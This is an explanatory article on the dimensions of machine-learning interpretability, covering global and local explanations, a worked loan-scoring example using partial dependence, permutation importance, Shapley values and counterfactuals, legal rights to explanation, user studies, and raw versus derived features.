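# Dimensions of interpretability: global and local explanations, raw features, derived features and prototypes, and how to match an explanation to data and task

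## What are the dimensions of interpretability?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a system behaves and why it gives the outputs it does. People need explanations because a training procedure, not a programmer, sets the system's rules by fitting them to data. The result can be millions of numbers in which even the system's makers cannot find a reason for any one decision. Researchers have therefore devised many kinds of explanation. An explanation may cover a whole system or a single decision, and it may consist of a few weighted quantities, pictures, or similar past cases. The dimensions of interpretability are the ways in which explanations, and the situations that call for them, differ.

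### Models, features and explanations

A model is a function that takes a description of a case, made up of quantities called features, and returns an output. A bank's credit model might take income, debt and the number of late payments as features and return "approve" or "refuse". For an image classifier, the features are the brightness values of the pixels and the output is a label such as "cat". In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) write the model as *b* and its prediction for a record *x* as *b*(*x*). A learning procedure produces *b* from past cases with known outcomes. They call *b* a black box if people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and the output gives no clue to it.

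On their account, an explanation is an interface between people and a decision maker, and it must be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Suppose a researcher builds a simple model *c* to stand in for *b*. Fidelity measures how closely the predictions of *c* match those of *b*, whereas accuracy compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes. If each model is right on 90% of cases but they err on different ones, they disagree on 20%, so *c* is a doubtful guide to *b* even though it predicts outcomes equally well. Even if the two models agreed on every case, *c* might reach its outputs in a different way. Faithfulness, a broader notion, is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually does.

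An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, as Kim and Doshi-Velez note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (2021). The usual examples are decision trees, short lists of if-then rules and linear models with few non-zero weights. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a rule list that other researchers fitted to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It predicts the risk of a stroke within a year, with competitive accuracy, using seven if-then statements that a doctor can follow from top to bottom.

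A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. A saliency map, for instance, shows how strongly an image classifier's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Post-hoc methods don't change the model, so they don't reduce its predictive performance, and many require only the ability to feed in inputs and observe outputs, which suits an outside auditor. But the explanation can be wrong even when the model's prediction is correct. Kim and Doshi-Velez cite a finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that many saliency methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for an untrained one that predicts at random. They attribute the delay in noticing this partly to confirmation bias, since the maps showed what people expected to see.

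Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an inherently interpretable model gives up. Murdoch and colleagues expect the loss to be small where the relationship being modelled is simple and larger where it is complex. When Kim and Doshi-Velez wrote, neural networks that are hard to interpret far outperformed the alternatives in computer vision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that interpretable models could handle most problems, perhaps all, given enough time and expertise, as Speith (2022) summarises in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. The type of model also doesn't determine how interpretable it is. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

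### Incompleteness

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapted a dictionary definition by adding "to a human", defining interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Their definition doesn't specify who the human is or what the explanation is for, and they spend most of the paper trying to answer those two questions.

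They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, a gap between what a system's designers specified and what people want from it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Sensors may give only a rough estimate of a missile's position, but engineers can quantify the error and reason formally about it. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified, because the missing consideration was left out of the problem's specification. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial from the same year, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) add that more data or a cleverer algorithm will not help.

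Murdoch and colleagues recount a hospital case that shows how such a gap comes about. Researchers had data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, and trained a model to predict death so that a hospital could prioritise high-risk patients. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. This was correct for the patients in the records, because those with asthma had received aggressive care that worked. But the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without that care, which the training objective did not cover. The prediction would have passed a test on further records from the same source. The researchers caught the problem because their model was a sum of separate terms, each covering one feature or a pair of features, and they could inspect each term individually. They still needed medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma term was dangerous.

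Doshi-Velez and Kim give five settings in which they expect such gaps. Nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so testing alone cannot establish its safety. A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A scientist who wants new knowledge cannot state beforehand what would count as knowledge. The stated objective can also differ from the real goal, as when a clinical system is designed to control cholesterol but doesn't account for whether patients will keep to the treatment. The fifth setting is a conflict between goals such as privacy and prediction quality. It fits the definition less neatly, since each goal may be fully specified and only the trade-off between them left unspecified.

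Many systems need no explanation on this view, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and validated the system in use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. The tutorial adds that people may use explanations to game the system, which is a reason to withhold them. The need for explanation can also disappear when a criterion is formally defined, because a developer can then test a model against it without understanding the model. Researchers have written such definitions for some privacy and fairness criteria. A year earlier, Lipton had similarly argued that people ask for interpretability when the formal training objective does not reflect the real consequences of deployment.

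### The two lists of dimensions

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a tool that helps prevent medical errors at the bedside and a tool that flags abusive posts on social media may need similar explanations, because both support a quick decision about one case. A biologist with days to study the main patterns in a large data set needs a different kind of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's first list gives four ways in which tasks may differ.

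- Global or local scope. A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves over all its inputs, such as which features govern galaxy formation. A local explanation is an account of one output, such as the refusal of a particular loan.
- Area and severity of incompleteness. The gap may lie in the inputs, the costs or the model's internal structure, among other places, and it may be narrow or wide. One engineer checks a self-driving car against a fixed list of sensor readings that would send it off the road; another wants assurance of safe urban driving, for which no complete list exists.
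- Time constraints. A nurse at the bedside has moments to take in an explanation, while an analyst looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours.
- User expertise. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases where a layperson sees two unrelated words. Experts may also prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

The second list concerns the explanations themselves. Its central term is the cognitive chunk, the basic unit of an explanation.

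- Form of the chunks. They may be raw features, which are quantities as recorded in the data; derived features, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diagnoses; or prototypes, which are cases chosen to represent many others.
- Number of chunks. A prototype can contain far more information than a feature, so a reader who copes with ten features may not cope with ten prototypes.
- Compositionality. An explanation can build a new unit out of raw ones and then make use of it, for example by defining "poor payment history" once and stating every later rule in terms of it.
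- Monotonicity and other interactions. In a monotone credit model a higher income never lowers the score, other things being equal. Where the effect of income reverses with age, the reader has to keep both features in mind together.
- Uncertainty and stochasticity. An explanation may present a patient's risk as a single figure or as a range, and it is an open question how well people understand the range.

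Doshi-Velez and Kim presented both lists as non-exhaustive hypotheses. Discovering such factors from data would mean recording how well many methods serve many real tasks, which would be expensive, so they suggested testing the listed hypotheses more cheaply, in experiments with people on simulated tasks. They changed the divisions within the year. In the tutorial, they kept scope, time and severity as properties of the problem, combined the questions about chunks into one factor, and moved the audience's training to the method side. The move makes some sense because what counts as a single chunk depends on what the reader already knows. That dependence also means that the two lists overlap, and that an experimenter who varies the form of an explanation must consider who is reading it.

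### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of test for the quality of an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help. This kind of test directly measures how well the system serves its purpose, but it is expensive, and its results are hard to compare across applications.

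Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. The experimenter may ask participants which of two explanations is better, which measures preference. Simulation tasks measure understanding more directly. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out which change to the input would alter it.

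Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights, and shows that a method scores well on it. This is easier than testing with people, but it assumes that earlier human studies have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, a question that counting can't answer. In their tutorial, they make the same point by asking whether an explanation with five units saves more patients than one with ten.

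Researchers still use the three levels as a standard vocabulary. Zhong (2026), for example, sorts evaluation strategies by them in *GFGE*. But tests with people remain uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a test with people, and 128 (0.7%) included one. This figure is probably too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed an abstract that merely mentioned participants. In a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, Nauta and colleagues found tests with users in one paper out of five, a share many times higher but still a small minority.

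### Other ways to divide the field

Lipton also contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, meaning models that people can understand directly, but separates three kinds of transparency more sharply than any other scheme discussed here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, for example that it provably converges to a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered features has algorithmic transparency but is neither simulatable nor decomposable, which is why Lipton rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Weights can mislead even in a decomposable model. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can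 be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the problem each one solves. Model explanation means building an understandable model that mimics the whole black box. Outcome explanation gives the reasons behind a single prediction. Inspection produces a picture or text about the black box's behaviour, such as a plot of how predictions change as one feature varies, without building a mimic. Transparent box design trains an understandable model directly from the data, with no black box involved. Only this scheme separates inspection from mimicry and records, for every method, the type of black box and the type of data it suits. The survey adopts the dimensions of scope, time and expertise from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Only a few of the works it reviewed took the user's expertise into account, and none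 included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two places where errors can enter. A model can misrepresent the data, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, and an explanation can misrepresent the model, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy, their term for faithfulness. The distinction matters most to scientists, because a faithful explanation of a badly fitting model tells them about the model but very little about nature. The third criterion, relevancy, depends on the audience. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want different information from the same genomic model.

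In a review of eleven papers on taxonomies of explanation methods, Speith found only three distinctions that recur across them: whether explanation is built in or post-hoc, whether it is global or local, and whether a post-hoc method works for any model or only for certain types. Otherwise, the taxonomies often classify the same method differently. For example, counterfactual explanations state a change to the input that would have changed the output. One taxonomy classifies them as local explanations and another as explanations by example. Both can be right, because "local" describes an explanation's scope and "example" describes its form.

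## What is the difference between a global and a local explanation, and when is each needed?

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over all its inputs, whereas a local one covers a single output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates global explanation with the SIR model of epidemics, a few differential equations whose parameters are the rates at which people catch a disease and recover from it. Anyone who has the equations can change a rate and work out how an outbreak would unfold. By contrast, an applicant who learns why a bank refused their loan still knows little about how the bank treats anyone else.

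We usually can't write down anything like the SIR equations for a large neural network. The textbook describes a full account of such a model as "often impossible" and local explanations as feasible in "somewhat sound ways". The global explanations researchers give for complex models are therefore usually summaries, such as curves or feature rankings, that average over many inputs. An average can be correct and still describe none of the cases behind it, which anyone can check by hand in a small enough model.

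### A loan model

Suppose that a bank computes a risk score from three features:

$$f(L, D, N) = 10 + 5L + 20DN$$

Here *L* is the number of late payments, *D* is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise, and *N* is 1 if the applicant does not own a home and 0 otherwise. The bank refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. The product *DN* equals 1 only when both conditions hold, so the model adds 20 points for high debt if the applicant does not own a home, and none if they do. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

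Forty percent of the applicants have high debt, and half don't own a home. Forty percent have no late payments, 30% have one, 20% have two and 10% have three, for an average of 1. The features are independent, so high debt is as common among owners as among non-owners. The average score is 10 + 5 + 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 19.

Someone who can read the formula needs no other global explanation. Owners and people without high debt score at most 25, so the bank refuses only non-owners with high debt and at least two late payments, who make up 6% of applicants. The methods below are for people who can't see the formula, or whose model's formula is too long to understand.

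### Partial dependence and permutation importance

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. An auditor who can submit applications and see the scores takes a sample of *n* applicants, gives all of them the same value *v* for feature *j*, leaves their other features alone and averages the resulting scores:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right)$$

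The term $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for everything about applicant *i* except feature *j*. Repeating the calculation for each value of *v* gives a curve.

For late payments, the curve is 14 + 5*v*, a straight line that rises by five points per late payment. This is right for every applicant because *L* enters the formula on its own. For debt, the average score is 25 when everyone has high debt and 15 when nobody does, so high debt adds 10 points on average. It adds 20 points for a non-owner and 0 for an owner, so the average is wrong for every applicant. The auditor can find this problem by plotting a separate line for each applicant, which is called an individual conditional expectation plot. Half of the debt lines would be flat and half would rise by 20 points.

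Correlated features cause a different error. Suppose that no owner in the data has high debt. The calculation assigns high debt to owners anyway and includes their unchanged scores in the average, so it still reports an effect of 10 points. But everyone who actually has high debt is a non-owner, for whom it adds 20 points. In a complex model the error can be worse, because the training data included no applicants like the invented ones, and the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

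Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions rely on a feature. The auditor needs to know the true outcomes as well as the scores, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the model's average error on the sample.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the applicants, which breaks its link with the outcome, and compute the error again.
3. Take the increase in error as the importance of that feature.

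In symbols, with $\tilde{X}_j$ for the data after shuffling and $\ell$ for the measure of error,

$$PI_j = \mathrm{E}\left[\ell\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j)\right)\right] - \mathrm{E}\left[\ell\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the true outcomes equal the scores plus random noise, and the auditor uses squared error. Shuffling debt changes an applicant's score only if the applicant does not own a home (half of applicants) and receives a different debt value (48% of the time). The scores of these 24% of applicants each change by 20 points, so the average squared error rises by 0.24 × 20² = 96. The same calculation gives increases of 80 for home ownership and 50 for late payments.

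Late payments rank last partly because squaring gives extra weight to large changes. If the features were ranked by average absolute change in the score, late payments would come first, with 5.4 points against 4.8 for debt and 4.0 for ownership. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of measure, which a reader of the chart may not notice. Permutation importance also doesn't show the direction of an effect. Debt's importance would still be 96 if high debt lowered the score, and that figure doesn't show that debt affects the score only for non-owners.

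### Shapley values and counterfactuals

An applicant with three late payments, high debt and no home has a score of 10 + 15 + 20 = 45, so the bank refuses the loan. This score is 26 points above the average, and a feature attribution divides these 26 points among the three features.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the points by imagining that someone reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Let *v*(*S*) be the expected score when only the features in the set *S* are known and the others vary as they do in the population. The contribution of feature *j* is the average change in expected score when it is revealed, over all possible orders:

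$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of features. Late payments are simple. Their term rises from its average of 5 to 15 whatever else is known, so they contribute 10 points.

Debt's contribution is harder to calculate because it depends on whether home ownership is already known. With neither known, the interaction term has an expected value of 4. If debt comes first, the term rises to 10, a gain of 6. If ownership comes first, the term rises to 8, and adding debt then takes it to 20, a gain of 12. The two orders are equally likely, so debt contributes the average, 9 points. Not owning a home adds 4 points if it comes before debt and 10 if it comes after, so it contributes 7. The three contributions add up to 10 + 9 + 7 = 26, because Shapley values always sum to the difference between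 the prediction and the average prediction.

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so software for large models has to use approximations or exploit the model's structure. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP's Python package had 193 million downloads by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a package for counterfactual explanations.

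The contributions depend on the comparison group. If the bank compares the same applicant only with other non-owners, the average score is 23. Late payments still contribute 10 points, but debt now contributes 12 and home ownership contributes nothing. The main reason for the refusal changes from late payments to debt, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Software computes a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's features that would bring the score below 40. Removing the high debt would bring the score to 25, and the bank would approve the loan. Owning a home would have the same effect. Cutting late payments from three to two would bring the score to exactly 40, and the bank would still refuse the loan. Cutting them to one would bring it to 35, and the bank would approve.

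Which change is smallest depends on how the software measures distance between applicants. Unless somebody supplies the information, the software can't account for the fact that one person could pay off the debt within a year and another never could. DiCE addresses this by offering several different counterfactuals. Another method, LORE, returns two if-then rules, one that covers the actual decision and one that would lead to the opposite decision. None of these methods can show that paying off debt makes a borrower less likely to default, because they describe the model, not why borrowers default.

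Shapley values and counterfactuals explain different things, and a reader who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion. The table gives both for debt and ownership in the loan model.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Shapley value of debt | Shapley value of ownership | Change in score if debt status switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, non-owner | 20% | +9 | +7 | −20 |
| High debt, owner | 20% | +3 | −7 | 0 |
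| No high debt, non-owner | 30% | −6 | +2 | +20 |
| No high debt, owner | 30% | −2 | −2 | 0 |

For a homeowner with high debt, the debt contributes +3 to the score. The homeowner might reasonably decide to pay it off, but the score would not change. The 3 points arise because the calculation reveals the debt before home ownership in half of the orders.

A local explanation can also name a sufficient set of features, one that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For an owner without high debt or late payments, any one of the three features is sufficient for approval, so there are three equally short explanations. A global explanation needs all three features, because no smaller set settles every decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves more generally that the global sufficient explanation is unique, while there can be exponentially many local ones.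 It also shows that for linear models the smallest sufficient set is computationally harder to find globally than locally. Because a decision can have several valid local explanations, a bank could give applicants whichever is most convenient for the bank.

### Cohort explanations and summaries built from local ones

In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) treat scope as a continuum, with "semi-local" explanations of groups of similar inputs in the middle. A cohort explanation describes a model's behaviour on a defined group of cases. In the loan model, dividing applicants into two cohorts, owners and non-owners, is enough to remove the misleading average. The score is 10 + 5*L* for every owner and 10 + 5*L* + 20*D* for every non-owner.

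The right groups are hard to find when nobody knows the formula. Sometimes the purpose of the explanation determines them, as when a regulator asks about women or about applicants over 60. Otherwise a method has to search for them. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) does this using local explanations. It computes every feature's contribution in every case, puts these contributions in a matrix and uses them to grow a decision tree that represents the whole model. A tree that separated owners from non-owners would recover the interaction that partial dependence missed.

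A more common global summary averages the size of each feature's Shapley values over all cases. For the loan model this gives 4.8 for debt, 4.0 for ownership and 4.0 for late payments. The analyst has to drop the signs first, because each feature's signed contributions cancel to zero when the cases explained are also the comparison group. Without the signs, the summary doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers scores. The 4.8 for debt also merges four different values (9, 3, 6 and 2), which a plot with one dot per case would preserve.

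A counterfactual that moves a whole group into another group may still leave its members unlike most of that other group. Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, look for a single change that would make a model treat the members of one group as members of another. They score each change on correctness, the fraction of the group that it carries into the target group, and coverage, the fraction of the target group that the changed cases resemble. In the loan example, taking one late payment off every refused applicant would get two thirds of them approved. Removing their high debt would get all of them approved, which is perfect correctness, but coverage would be poor because they would resemble only about a tenth of the applicants the bank already approves. Most approved applicants own a home or have fewer late payments.

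Plumb and colleagues argue that averaging local explanations would not reliably produce such group changes, because the results might contradict one another. The change from group A to group C should equal the change from A to B followed by the change from B to C, but separate local explanations don't guarantee this. Plumb and colleagues' algorithm guarantees it by expressing every change relative to one reference group.

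They tested the method on gene-activity measurements from single cells, among other data. The obvious alternative, subtracting one group's average from another's, gave many hundreds of differences, and applying only the 250 largest did not reliably move cells from one group to the other. Their algorithm found much shorter lists that still worked and were consistent with existing biological knowledge. They did not test the explanations on human readers, but used the length of the list as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand.

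### Matching scope to purpose

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations matter for scientific understanding and detecting bias, and local ones when someone needs a justification for a specific decision. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), researchers who use models to make discoveries do mostly rely on global interpretations, because they want patterns that hold across the data. It adds that local interpretations are increasingly important for discoveries about subgroups. A biologist who averaged over two types of cell could make the same mistake as the auditor who reported that high debt subtracts 10 points.

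Policy decisions also call for global explanations. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* gives the example of a change in economic policy, where one estimate of the overall effect is more useful than thousands of local explanations. A firm choosing between two models likewise needs a global explanation, because it needs to know how each will perform on future cases.

Bias detection fits this scheme less well, because a thorough audit needs explanations at more than one scope. An explanation of one decision can't reveal a pattern of discrimination. A refused non-owner who learns that debt contributed 9 points has no reason to suspect that owners with the same debt aren't penalized for it. The global average of 10 points also hides this difference, so an auditor worried about the treatment of non-owners needs the cohort explanation. But if the model used an applicant's race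 only in a few borderline cases, even a cohort summary might show a negligible effect, while a counterfactual for one of those cases would show that the decision changes with race.

Someone who must act on a single case usually needs a local explanation, but a global one may help them decide how much to rely on the model. A doctor might want to know why a system flagged a particular patient and also which kinds of patients it tends to misclassify.

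### Legal duties to explain individual decisions

Several laws require reasons for individual decisions, so lenders need local explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The rule's official commentary allows lenders to pick the reasons in more than one way, for example by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed. As in the Shapley calculation, changing the comparison group can change which reason comes first.

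Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person concerned can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. State and colleagues note that the words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and that legal scholars have long argued over whether the right exists. In their view, nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding it.

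The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this argument in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. It ruled that Article 15, which gives people access to information about how their data is processed, entitles the person concerned to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which comes close to a counterfactual explanation.

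Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated.

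It is unclear when a refused borrower can first rely on this right. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as revised by a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so on a plain reading the right is already in force. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are among the exceptions and apply only from 2 December 2027, so borrowers may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then. Some may be unable to do so even afterwards, because high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

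### What experiments with users have found

Few experiments directly compare global and local explanations. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowd workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They compared four styles of explanation, two global and two local. One global style described how strongly each feature influenced predictions, and the other described how outcomes varied across groups in the training data. One local style described which changes to a defendant's features would have altered the prediction, and the other described what had happened to similar defendants in the training data.

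The local styles were better at exposing unfairness that affected particular cases, as the scheme of matching scope to purpose would predict. However, the statistical support is thin, because only one of the contrasts reached p < 0.05. Participants' existing attitudes to algorithms and their own criteria for fairness also affected how they responded to each style, which makes it harder to recommend one style for everyone, even for a single task.

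State and colleagues studied legal experts, who have a professional interest in whether explanations satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant and considered a model that had refused a customer credit. All nine saw a global SHAP plot. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot for the individual customer, a pair of DiCE counterfactuals or a pair of LORE rules.

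The experts preferred the local explanations, which they found clearer and more intuitive. They complained that the global plot contained nothing about the customer's own case, and one expert could not see how to build "a coherent argument" for creditworthiness from it. Some still wanted both. The two interviewees who commented on scope favoured a combination, and one of them wanted the global explanation first.

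Despite this preference, most of the experts found the explanations unhelpful for understanding the decision or judging whether it was lawful. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but not that they would help anyone check its fairness. Several participants wanted a justification, a reason why the bank was entitled to decide as it did, which none of the methods provides. The experts' answers barely changed when the refusal was a mistake.

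The study's design limits what we can conclude from this about global and local explanations. The question was about one customer's refusal, which nearly everyone would expect a local explanation to suit better. The questionnaire also always showed the global plot before the local explanations, and it included only one global format. If the experts had been checking the bank's whole lending policy for discrimination, they might well have ranked the methods differently.

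In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) used a task that calls for a global judgement. Their 196 participants imagined that they ran a company and had to assess classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. A control group of 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a visual explanation with a global map of how many images the classifier was uncertain about, next to individual images marked as certain or uncertain.

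This group placed more trust in the classifier that the researchers had designed to be more reliable. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, that classifier averaged 2.9 and the other 3.5. But it had fewer uncertain images on the map and more sensible labels on the individual images, so either could have produced the difference. When asked what had decided their judgement, 36 participants named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual images. Newen and colleagues infer that combining global and local views helps, but they never showed either view alone, so the experiment did not test this. The visual explanation also did not produce more satisfaction or trust than the accuracy figures alone, and some participants found its coloured background confusing.

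Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether global explanations are worth adding to local ones. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that global explanations improved understanding or kept users from trusting a model too much in some studies, but increased the workload without improving performance in others. They propose that the type of task accounts for the conflict. In a data-driven task, users work with a structured table of variables, for example to predict whether an offender will reoffend. In an information-driven task, they look for something in text, images or video, such as a tumour in a scan.

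The proposed mechanism is plausible. If a system circles a suspected tumour, a radiologist can judge whether it is right by looking at the spot, without knowing how the system works in general. Nobody can check a predicted risk of reoffending by looking at a row of numbers, so users want to know how the model treats each variable. In line with this, Ziadeh and Knoche find that global explanations help in data-driven tasks but not in information-driven ones.

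Their evidence for this is slight. The comparison uses about four studies, and the survey cites one of them as showing both that global explanations helped and that they had no effect. Its overview table also lists one of the two studies that found no benefit as using quantitative data, which would make it data-driven. With so few studies, reclassifying one removes most of the pattern.

Users may also need explanations they don't ask for. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend providing global explanations in information-driven tasks, even though they report that people seldom request them. Tired users tend to look only at what the system has highlighted, and a global explanation could warn them about what the system is likely to miss.

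Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts rely less on local explanations, because they can judge a case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. The legal experts in the credit study leaned toward local explanations, but they were advising on one customer's refusal and were not specialists in credit risk. Most studies can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey recruited the domain experts the system was intended for, and the rest relied on crowd workers or data analysts.

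## Should an explanation be stated in raw or derived features?

The loan model was easy to explain because it computed with debt, home ownership and late payments, which are also the terms an applicant would use. Most models don't compute with such familiar terms. An image classifier computes with thousands of brightness values, and a text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the vocabulary of an explanation from the model's input features. A designer can state the explanation in raw features or in derived features that people have names for.

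Neither raw nor derived features suit every reader. Derived features are usually quicker to understand, but they add a translation step between the model and the reader, and the translation can be wrong.

### Model-ready and interpretable features

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, distinguish model-ready features, whose form gives the model its best predictions, from interpretable features, which people can use to make decisions. An interpretable feature may be raw or derived. Model-ready features often differ from either kind, because developers transform the data before training. For example, many models can't accept a category such as the name of a wilderness area, so one-hot encoding replaces it with a true-or-false column for every possible area. Developers also standardise numbers, so an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784, the number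 of standard deviations above the average.

Zytek and colleagues propose a list of properties that a feature may need. These are the main ones for readers who are not developers:

- Readable. The reader can tell what the words refer to. "Age" is readable and "x12" is not.
- Understandable. The feature is a real-world quantity that the reader can reason about. In a model that predicts a car's top speed, horsepower qualifies, but normalised horsepower does not.
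- Meaningful. The reader has reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome.
- Trackable. The reader can trace the value back to the raw data behind it.
- Simulatable. The reader could recompute the value. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

A feature can be understandable without being meaningful. In a model that predicts risk to children, one feature recorded whether the parents' dates of birth were missing. The model treated two missing dates as a sign of lower risk, and an expert could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child. Better wording would not have helped, because everyone already understood the feature.

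Some transforms restore readability without reducing accuracy. Software can merge one-hot columns back into a single category, so that "gender is female: true" becomes "gender: female". It can also reverse standardisation. One standard deviation of elevation in the forest data is 280 metres, so a linear model's weight of 14 per standard deviation equals 0.05 per metre.

Other transforms discard information. Grouping ages into infant, toddler and teenager gives child-welfare workers categories they already use, but it hides any difference in how the model treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation in anything other than model-ready features risks lower fidelity. They also warn that a developer could hide the effect of race on a prediction of reoffending by including race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

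Merging features can also make an explanation less misleading. In the loan model, a homeowner with high debt saw a contribution of +3 for debt and −7 for home ownership, although paying off the debt would not have changed the score. If the bank merged the two into "financial position", a single contribution of −4 would replace the misleading +3 and the −7. The bank could also merge features to conceal one of them, so an auditor needs to know what went into each derived feature.

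### What users wanted in five projects

Zytek and colleagues base their scheme on five projects in which they built models or explanations for experts in other fields. One project was on child-welfare screening, where social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 features gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features. They struggled with wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" and preferred plain wording such as "the child has no siblings". They also questioned features that seemed unrelated to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid.

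In online education, the most useful features were abstractions. Teachers and course designers cared more about "participation" than about the measures it combines, such as hours of video watched or the number of forum posts, but they still needed to see how participation was calculated.

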